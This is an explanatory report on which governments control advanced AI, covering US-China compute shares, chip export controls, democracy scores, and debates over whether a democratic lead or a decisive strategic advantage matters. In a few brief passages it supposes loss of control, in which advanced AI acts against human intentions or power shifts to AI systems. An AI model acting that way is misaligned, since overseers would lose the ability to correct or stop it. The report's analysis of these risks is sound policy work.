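# Which governments control advanced AI, and how much it matters

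## What does it mean for a country to control advanced AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes mostly from companies in the United States and China. American voters choose their government in regular elections, while in China the Communist Party governs and allows no rival for power. Many people in both countries expect AI to change economies, armies and policing. They disagree about whether it matters which government ends up controlling the most capable systems, and about how much it matters compared with other things, such as which companies own the systems or how fast everyone is building them.

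Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and states on the scale of the industrial revolution. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, whatever its effect on the world. Researchers dispute the term AGI. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) adopt a close variant of this definition but note that others avoid the term or prefer "transformative AI".

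A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Analysts often measure it in multiples of the H100, a 2022 chip designed by the American company Nvidia. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and alter it. No government can recall the copies after publication, which limits every form of control discussed below.

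### Four kinds of control

A state can control AI at four points, and its control can be strong at one and weak at another.

Governments can control the inputs to advanced AI, which are chips, energy and data. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips. Governments can also influence developers through law, ownership or pressure. The US Defense Department did this when it labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Governments can decide how the police, the army and public services use AI, as when Chinese security agencies deployed facial recognition across the region of Xinjiang. They can also decide what other countries may buy, which the United States does by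 licensing exports of advanced chips.

Private ownership complicates the question of American control, because the American lead in AI is mostly a lead of private firms under American law. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Segal at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024.

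Private firms build most of the AI in China too. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) credits them with most of the growth there and describes the state as supporting them with an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, a national network to pool computing resources, and state-backed laboratories in several cities. But Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands the relationship, even where its interests and the firms' diverge. He considers it unsettled whether the US government has the same command over American firms.

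### The balance in late 2026

The American advantage is largest in compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was between 60% and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter. The older, often-quoted figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from a different Epoch dataset, on the performance of computing clusters in May 2025, so the two datasets do not show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%.

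All these figures count chips by location, so China's totals leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented machines at roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, which would give Chinese firms about a quarter more than they have at home. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total at the time, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

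China's domestic production cannot yet fill the gap. Huawei, its main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States also depends on a foreign supplier, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Electricity is the input where China is ahead. Heffernan reports that it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

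Spending follows the same pattern as compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation from October, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The private investment figures probably overstate the American lead, because they exclude Chinese government funds.

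On the models themselves the two countries are much closer, and the measurements disagree about the trend:

| Who measured, and when reported | What they compared | Estimated Chinese lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models | about 8 months | widening |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | leading Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months | narrowing, from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
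| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | overall capability of US and Chinese models | about 6.5 months | none given |

The American estimate comes from a government with a stake in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares it with an independent index, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. The British finding, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports, covers only open-weight Chinese models. A lag of four to eight months fits all three, but a more exact estimate is hard because the gap depends so much on the task. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, topped a public coding leaderboard. The same month, the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of turning known software flaws into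 working attacks. On that test, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study.

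### How chip export controls work

Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, defines which AI chips count as advanced, and sellers need a licence from it to ship them to listed countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the list covered about 40 countries until November 2026. A further rule required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, and others case by case. It can therefore loosen or tighten the controls a good deal without changing which chips they cover.

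The present US export controls date from 7 October 2022. BIS reinforced them a year later, with the stated purpose of limiting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Limiting China's ability to make chips has become more important over time. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which is the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chipmaking equipment and more goods made outside the United States (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

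In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the computing power that most countries could buy, according to The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it loosened the controls on China itself. BIS began reviewing applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers would not face shortages. Even so, when the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast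 Asia, BIS returned every application without action, according to ChinaTalk.

The latest change restricts how Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. A company that could not buy a restricted chip could generally still rent time on one in, say, Malaysia, and Epoch AI described this as mostly legal earlier in 2026. On 16 November BIS issued a rule against it, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more compute than roughly 760 H100s provide. They also need one for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for certain American buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, again with exceptions, and notes that the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

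How much the rule will slow Chinese developers depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would set the country's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, which rank videos or products, and a broad reading of that exemption could exempt much more. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese firms can still rent compute there.

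### The two political systems

American voters elect a president every four years and the whole House of Representatives every two. Congress can impeach and remove a president, override a veto and withhold money, and the courts can strike down presidential orders. Chinese voters cannot remove their national leaders. The Communist Party's top bodies choose the leader, the legislature confirms the choice, and the courts answer to the party, so no institution outside the party can overrule it.

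V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, turns such differences into scores. For each of several hundred indicators, typically five or more experts on a country give independent ratings, which V-Dem combines into indices from 0 to 1. It also sorts countries into four classes. A liberal democracy has free and fair elections, working checks on the executive and equal civil liberties. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker checks. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair, and a closed autocracy does not let voters choose their rulers in multiparty elections. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the current count at 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies.

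China is a closed autocracy in the bottom tenth of V-Dem's liberal democracy ranking. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy; it has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which put it 51st of 179 countries. These scores are expert judgements and carry some error, but even the top of V-Dem's range for 2025 (0.51 to 0.62) is well below the 2024 score.

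Most of the decline is in other institutions' checks on the president. The index for Congress's constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, and the one for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The election scores hardly moved, partly because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 figures are still based on the 2024 vote. By these scores, Americans could remove their rulers about as easily as before, but other institutions had become much less likely to overrule those rulers. The gap with China remains very large on both elections and constraints.

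### Three rival answers

People who accept these facts still draw different conclusions from them. Some think the political system of the country in control matters most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells frontier models in competition with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, but the argument may still be right.

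Another answer is that control depends mainly on commercial structure and data. Segal observes that the leading companies understand the technology better than their regulators, could set standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from compute or models. If so, who owns the systems and the data, and on what terms, matters more than which country the data centre is in.

The last answer is that the race or the technology itself matters more than who leads. Negele and colleagues include a shift of power to AI systems themselves among the possible effects of AGI, and a system that nobody can control is dangerous under any government. Anthropic partly agrees. It expects a close race to push firms in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and concludes that the democracies should widen their lead. The same premise could also be a reason for both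 sides to slow down.

The three answers lead to different expectations. If the political system is decisive, the same technology should have different effects in the two countries. If ownership and data are decisive, the effects should vary more from company to company than from government to government, and if the race is, developers in both countries should cut similar corners under similar pressure. An answer may also hold for one outcome and fail for another. The outcomes in dispute are these:

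- repression, meaning how far a government can use AI to watch, censor and punish people;
- war, including whether a lead in AI would let one state coerce the others;
- loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against human intentions and people cannot stop it;
- the distribution of benefits, both within countries and between them;
- long-run freedom to change course, meaning whether people could later replace rulers, laws or AI systems that they had come to regret.

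## Why might it matter which political system leads?

People who think the political system matters most usually want the democracies to lead in AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever controls the most advanced AI will have great power over everyone else.
2. Authoritarian rulers would use that power to repress their own people and to set the rules for other countries.
3. Elections, courts and a free press would restrain a democratic government that had the same power.
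4. Trying to get ahead would not create a danger as bad as the one it prevents.
5. Democracies should therefore reach advanced AI first and keep their lead.

Defenders of a democratic lead in AI focus mostly on power and repression. They do less to show that pursuing the lead is safe enough. They need to show this because a democratic lead could be desirable and still not be worth the risks of pursuing it.

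### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues on military grounds that it matters which political system leads in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

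Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey one leader would never mutiny or join a revolt. He writes that he prefers democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that lets people experiment and correct their errors.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace in the way he expected it to improve health. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, and it can improve surveillance and propaganda, which helps autocrats. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use its lead to build military superiority. The coalition would also offer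 the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, until even its adversaries would do better by joining than by competing. He called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

By January 2026 Amodei was paying much more attention to the danger from democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power or entrench it. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI, autocratic rule and high-tech surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come next, ahead of autocracies that merely host large data centres, and AI companies (including his own) come last. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at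 home, but would let them develop autonomous weapons and AI for military strategy under close oversight, because they need both for defence.

In May 2026 Anthropic turned the argument into a policy programme. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules and gives Washington leverage over Beijing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted them faster in its economy and its army, and cheap Chinese data centres serve a growing part of the world, especially poorer countries. Measurements in 2026 put the lead at four to eight months, so Anthropic wants roughly to triple it.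 BIS has since acted on one of Anthropic's requests with its November rule on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Anthropic uses these scenarios to illustrate its case for a policy and attaches no probabilities to them. Neither covers the important case in which the United States wins a commanding lead and then misuses it, although Anthropic's chief executive had ranked abuse by democracies second among his worries four months earlier. The company's commercial interest in the conclusion applies to his essays too.

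### Power and repression

Technological superiority decided the Gulf War but not the war in Afghanistan, which the United States left in 2021 as the Taliban returned to power. Governments fight most wars for limited aims and will accept only limited casualties and expense, so a large lead in AI might give a state less control over foreign countries than Aschenbrenner expects. A government can control its own population more easily because it already has the police, the courts and access to the telephone networks. The argument about repression could therefore be right even if the military forecasts are wrong. Amodei describes a world in which several powers have comparable AI and none can conquer the others, but each can repress its own population.

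If a government can automate repression with AI that is good enough but not the best, a lead of 12 to 24 months would delay the worst of it in China by a year or two, not prevent it. Defenders of a lead therefore need to explain what democracies would do in the meantime. The most concrete suggestion is in Amodei's 2024 essay, which imagines democracies supplying uncensored information and AI services that autocrats lack the technical means to block. This might help dissidents a good deal, but it assumes that censors with their own AI, a year or two behind, could not keep up.

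The evidence of repression is strongest inside China. Anthropic and Amodei both cite the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and few of their critics dispute that the Party would use better AI for similar purposes. Its intentions abroad are much harder to establish. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know them and that the Party might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence, but he considers the history of comparable dictatorships too grim for anyone to rely on that.

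*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026), a reply to Anthropic by a citizen of a US ally, accepts Anthropic's account of how China uses AI but argues that it proves too little. Anthropic lists Chinese censorship, hacking and military uses. A similar list for the United States would include hacking, the use of AI in wars that the reply considers illegal, and pressure on a company that resisted some military uses. The lists are not equivalent, since nothing on the American one resembles Xinjiang. But the reply argues that a case for trusting one government more has to examine both, and Anthropic's paper examines only China.

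The same author sees an advantage in the Party's fear of losing power. A party that tolerates no rivals has a strong motive to stop an AI system that it cannot control. That motive would not help much if local officials hid bad news from their superiors, as the author worries they might. The same fear also gives the Party a reason to use obedient AI against its citizens. The fear may therefore make loss of control less likely but repression more likely, and people will weigh it differently depending on which they fear more.

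### Better for whom?

In 2025 a user of the online forum LessWrong, a citizen of neither the US nor China, asked why people assume that AGI under the American government would be better than AGI under the Chinese one. The post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG the US government), drew a long series of replies. Many of them fail to distinguish three claims that a person could accept or reject separately: that democracy is better for its own citizens, that it is better for foreigners, and that a democracy with advanced AI would stay democratic.

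Showing that democracy is better for its own citizens would mean comparing how democratic and authoritarian governments with similar technology treat their people. On political freedom, the existing comparison clearly favours the United States, even after the recent fall in its V-Dem score.

The distribution of wealth is more contested. One LessWrong respondent expects China to share the gains from AI more equally, arguing that American growth has gone mostly to the rich while the Chinese Communist Party keeps the country's billionaires under control. Another answers that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to support household spending even in a downturn. That respondent also thinks American policy could change quickly if AI took many people's jobs, since voters can replace the government every few years. Neither system has yet had to distribute wealth produced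 with little human labour, so today's inequality figures are a weak guide to how either would do it.

Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, so they need a different kind of evidence, namely how a country behaves towards others that cannot resist it. Defenders of an American lead can reasonably argue, as a respondent in the LessWrong discussion does, that the United States has mostly let other countries run their own affairs, even when its nuclear weapons gave it extreme military dominance. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use the monopoly to conquer its rivals. In the 1990s it had no military equal, yet it failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

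This record is probably the best evidence the defenders have, but it is ambiguous. American leaders and voters may not have wanted an empire, or coercion may have been too difficult, in which case AI that made it easy would remove the restraint. Cases in which the United States could easily have imposed its will and chose not to would help distinguish these explanations. The record also contains many wars and interventions far from American borders. China has fought much less abroad in recent decades, but it has also had less power to use, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

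American ideals could either threaten or protect foreigners. One respondent observes that Americans tend to regard democracy as right for everyone, while a Chinese government might regard its own philosophy as suited only to China and leave foreigners to theirs. The respondent finds American values more appealing, but thinks that a belief in universal truths makes worldwide domination by a single power more likely. Others draw the opposite conclusion, because a country that professes equal rights for all gives foreigners something to appeal to, and because the United States is home to immigrants from almost everywhere, many of whom care what happens to the countries they came from.

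People outside the United States and China might also reasonably want to know which side their own country is on. *China won't win the AI race* says that its author, as a citizen of a US ally, would probably prefer an American victory, but that people elsewhere might understandably not. It cites a Gallup poll in which net global approval of both countries was negative. That result weakens any claim that either government has the world's consent to set global rules, though it doesn't show which would treat foreigners worse.

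The defenders' own reasoning makes it doubtful that a democracy with advanced AI would stay democratic. If autocrats are limited by the need for human enforcers, so are elected leaders who want to ignore a court or an election result, and AI would weaken that limit for them too. Amodei accepts this, noting that AI tools need so few operators that they could get around the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding. For example, he thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. Until recently no agency could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could use them to work out most citizens' loyalties.

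Past survival rates of democracies are useful evidence on this point but not sufficient, because no democracy has yet faced the possibility of an army or police force that needs few people. It also matters whether safeguards such as legislative control over military AI still work when officials can no longer obstruct an order by refusing to carry it out. Several LessWrong respondents answer worries about the current president by noting that the United States changes presidents regularly. That is a good answer if advanced AI develops over decades, but if the decisive period is short, whoever is in office at the time matters more than the long-run average across presidents.

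The case for an American lead can hold even if there is considerable doubt that the United States will remain a democracy. Because China is already a closed autocracy, defenders of an American lead need only show that it would be better on average, counting the futures in which American democracy fails. Even a moderate chance that democracy survives could be enough, unless an undemocratic United States would be much worse than China.

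### The long-run version

Some defenders judge the matter over a much longer period. They think most of the people who will ever live are not yet born, and that many of them may live under whatever political order exists when superintelligence arrives. They concede that the average person's welfare could be fairly high under lasting Communist Party rule. A party that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police ordinary speech, since dissent would no longer threaten it. Superintelligence might also plan an economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to a vast famine.

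These concessions are speculative. Entrenched dictatorships have rarely loosened their control, and freedom of speech is worth little when speech cannot change anything. But the concessions matter because they shift the argument from present-day abuses, terrible as those are, to whether a society can keep improving.

These defenders prefer an American lead, mainly because they think it would be better for moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many societies came to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals more seriously. Our own generation has probably not found all of its moral mistakes. Later generations may have to decide, for example, what they owe to digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences of their own. People who can argue openly and live in different ways seem more likely to notice such mistakes than people under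 an official ideology. This is close to Aschenbrenner's point about error correction. The defenders also expect a Chinese project to put less effort into research on keeping very advanced AI under human control, because most of that research has come from Western countries.

None of this requires believing that Western culture is superior. Taiwan is a liberal democracy and shares much of its heritage with mainland China. A respondent in the LessWrong discussion cites a 2011 study by Christian Welzel, who used survey data from 87 countries to measure support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. Japan ranked above the United States and Britain, and the gap between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge. If he is right, the long-run argument is about institutions, and it would apply less and less to the United States if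 the country lost them.

It is also unclear whether American pluralism would outlast AGI even if the constitution did. Pluralism depends partly on governments and employers needing the cooperation of millions of people who think differently. If copies of a few AI systems did most of the work, the country could keep holding elections and still lose much of the variety that the long-run argument relies on. Another respondent suggests that superintelligence would be so far beyond both political systems that the differences between them would hardly affect what it did. Both points are reasons to put less weight on which country develops advanced AI first and more on how people design the systems and who can correct them afterwards, though neither is a reason to prefer China.

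### From an American lead to a better world

Even if the United States would use advanced AI better than China would, the world would not necessarily gain from the United States racing to build it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) distinguishes between finishing a race ahead of China and being better off than under some other policy. The United States could finish a race with more power than China and still be poorer, less safe or less free than if it had never raced.

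The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety group at MIT, thinks this is the likely result. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he calls Amodei's entente a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Everyone would then lose, whichever country finished first, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. On that assumption, the differences between governments hardly matter. Tegmark also thinks an American attempt to dominate virtually guarantees a Chinese one. He proposes instead that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest. These would allow AI tools that people can control and hold back AGI until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees.

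A commenter on Tegmark's essay attributes the disagreement to how people rate two risks, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%. Even if the guess is right, the decision to seek a lead depends on how much doing so would change each risk, and nobody has good estimates of either change. If seeking a lead cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by ten percentage points and raised the chance of loss of control by five, someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should favour it, but someone who considers loss of control three times as bad should not.

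Other critics worry about how foreign governments would react. A state that sets out to dominate gives its rivals a reason to arm themselves or sabotage its projects, and it may unsettle allies who would come to depend on it. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's argument itself makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The paper draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who attributed the persistence of existential threats through the 20th century to governments putting national security above the security of humanity.

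Aschenbrenner replies that cooperation between equals would not work. If a few months could decide who dominates, each side would be tempted to break a treaty and would expect the other to do the same. He wants the democracies to get ahead first and then enforce safety rules on everyone, much as the United States backed the treaty system against the spread of nuclear weapons. A country with a two-year lead could also spend six months on safety during the most dangerous period, which a two-month lead would not allow. Anthropic likewise expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

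These replies assume that the leader would use some of its lead to make AI safer, and the record so far is not encouraging. In 2023 many prominent figures signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. *China won't win the AI race* points out that American companies ignored the letter even though they were clearly ahead of Chinese ones. Governments might behave differently under greater danger, but defenders would have a stronger case if they could name the rule or institution that would make the leader slow down.

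Policymakers rarely get to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. One LessWrong respondent describes a more realistic choice between China building AGI 3 to 6 months after the United States and building it 6 to 12 months after. The value of the longer lead depends on what the United States would do with the extra months.

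## Would a lead in AI become lasting power over other countries?

A lead of a few months in AI matters little if a rival soon catches up, or if better AI doesn't give a country more power over others. To gain that power, the leading country has to use its AI in its economy or armed forces, and this has to produce goods, weapons or influence that other countries lack. Other governments then have to make concessions before the advantage disappears.

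Jacob Stokes examines this conversion in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain dominance by building it. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion might prove unworkable. Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power. Each could work in more than one direction:

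- boosted economic growth and productive capacity, which would pay for weapons, aid and investment abroad but could also enrich the leader's trading partners;
- consolidated influence over the global information environment, for example if much of the world relied on one country's AI for news and advice, though governments could block foreign systems;
- new military capabilities, which count only once the armed forces have built the weapons and learned to use them;
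- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which would probably strike first in the country with the most advanced systems;
- downstream political effects, such as unrest among people whose jobs AI had taken.

Loss of control or political unrest could leave the leading country weaker than before, so an estimate that counts only growth and weapons overstates what that country stands to gain.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

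In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough to make "complete world domination" possible.

People who expect a lead in AI to become lasting power usually start from AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a small lead could grow once one side automates that research. Better AI would find further improvements faster, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built up an industrial and eventually a military advantage.

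In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that a lead of only a few months could be enough, because that could be the gap between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

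A country might also gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, without threatening anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative analysis by the research group Forethought, considers whether the leader in AI could come to make up most of the world economy. Today a country cannot quickly turn higher output into more workers. With AGI, it could spend that output on chips and robots that do more work and raise output further. In the paper's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large as another grows twice as fast and its share of the total keeps rising.

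Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. It would need to produce more than half of world output before it could outgrow them. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

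Forethought considers copying the most serious objection. It tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### When a head start lasts

The economic gap that a lead in AI creates depends heavily on how soon other countries copy the leader. Suppose two economies start at the same size. AI raises growth in the first to 30% a year, a common benchmark for explosive growth, while the second continues at 5%. After ten years the first has grown about 13.8-fold and the second about 1.6-fold, so the first is about 8.5 times larger. If the second also reaches 30% growth after one year, the first stays only about 1.24 times larger.

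| When the second economy reaches 30% growth | Ratio after one year | Ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| after 1 year | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| after 3 years | 1.24 | 1.90 |
| after 5 years | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| not within ten years | 1.24 | 8.46 |

Every row starts with the same lead. The outcome depends on whether and when the second economy's growth rate catches up. If, after the first year, it could reach 35% growth by copying, it would draw level in less than six more years.

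By the same arithmetic, a half-year delay, roughly China's present lag in models, would leave a ratio of only 1.11. But China's growth could lag much further behind than its models do, because running AI throughout an economy takes a great deal of compute, and the United States has a far larger lead in compute than in models.

Tobias Sytsma's RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines whether the side that is behind in AI catches up. It models two competing blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening it, so that nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance in time to matter.

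The simplest case has plentiful hardware and investment that responds quickly. Call the gap in quality *x* and the gap in use *z*. Once the initial head start is over, they change as follows:

- rate of change of *x* = β*z* − *ax*
- rate of change of *z* = ρ*x* − *bz*

β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ is how much improvements in AI widen its use. The gap in quality shrinks at rate *a* as the follower copies the leader, and the gap in use shrinks at rate *b* as the follower adopts AI. If the gap in use holds steady, *z* equals ρ*x*/*b*. Substituting this into the first line shows that the gap in quality grows when βρ is greater than *ab*, which means that learning and adoption reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up.

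In Sytsma's model, a lead widens if βρ is greater than *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two gaps fade. In one example, β and ρ are both 0.9 and *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so βρ is 0.81, *ab* is 0.04, and the lead widens. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and *a* and *b* are both 0.25, so βρ is 0.005, *ab* is 0.0625, and the lead disappears. An intelligence explosion makes *a* negative, because the gap in quality then reinforces itself, so the condition for a widening lead always holds.

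Scarce hardware slows the leader, but the follower may still not catch up. The leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres, which let it use AI more widely, learn more and earn more. In most cases, slow investment only delays the widening of the gap between them.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, choosing each value at random from a wide range. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Lengthening the initial lead from 3 months to 24 hardly changed how often it faded, although it made extreme gaps more common. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which the feedback matters more than the initial lead.

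These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. His range for the rate at which a technology gap feeds itself or fades runs from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, with every value treated as equally likely. About five in eight simulations therefore include an intelligence explosion by assumption, as did 96% of the cases that reached a 100-fold gap. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should expect extreme gaps far less often.

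Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A moderately strong policy of denying the leader chips and limiting its expansion prevented a 100-fold gap in about two thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of the cases with one. Most of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain are in the United States and allied countries, so the United States could use this policy against a Chinese lead more easily than China could use it against an American one.

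The model assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace all human labour, and it leaves out alliances, war and loss of control. Sytsma also says that economic dominance would not by itself let a country coerce others. A government with 100 times its rival's income could buy a lot of influence, but a rival with nuclear weapons might still refuse its demands.

### Copying, factories and slow adoption

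A leading country that wanted to prevent copying would have to restrain its own companies. American AI firms would want to sell to foreign manufacturers, and each would fear losing the business to a competitor. Forethought imagines an American superintelligence telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. Stopping such sales would cost the United States income in the short run and might send the customers to China.

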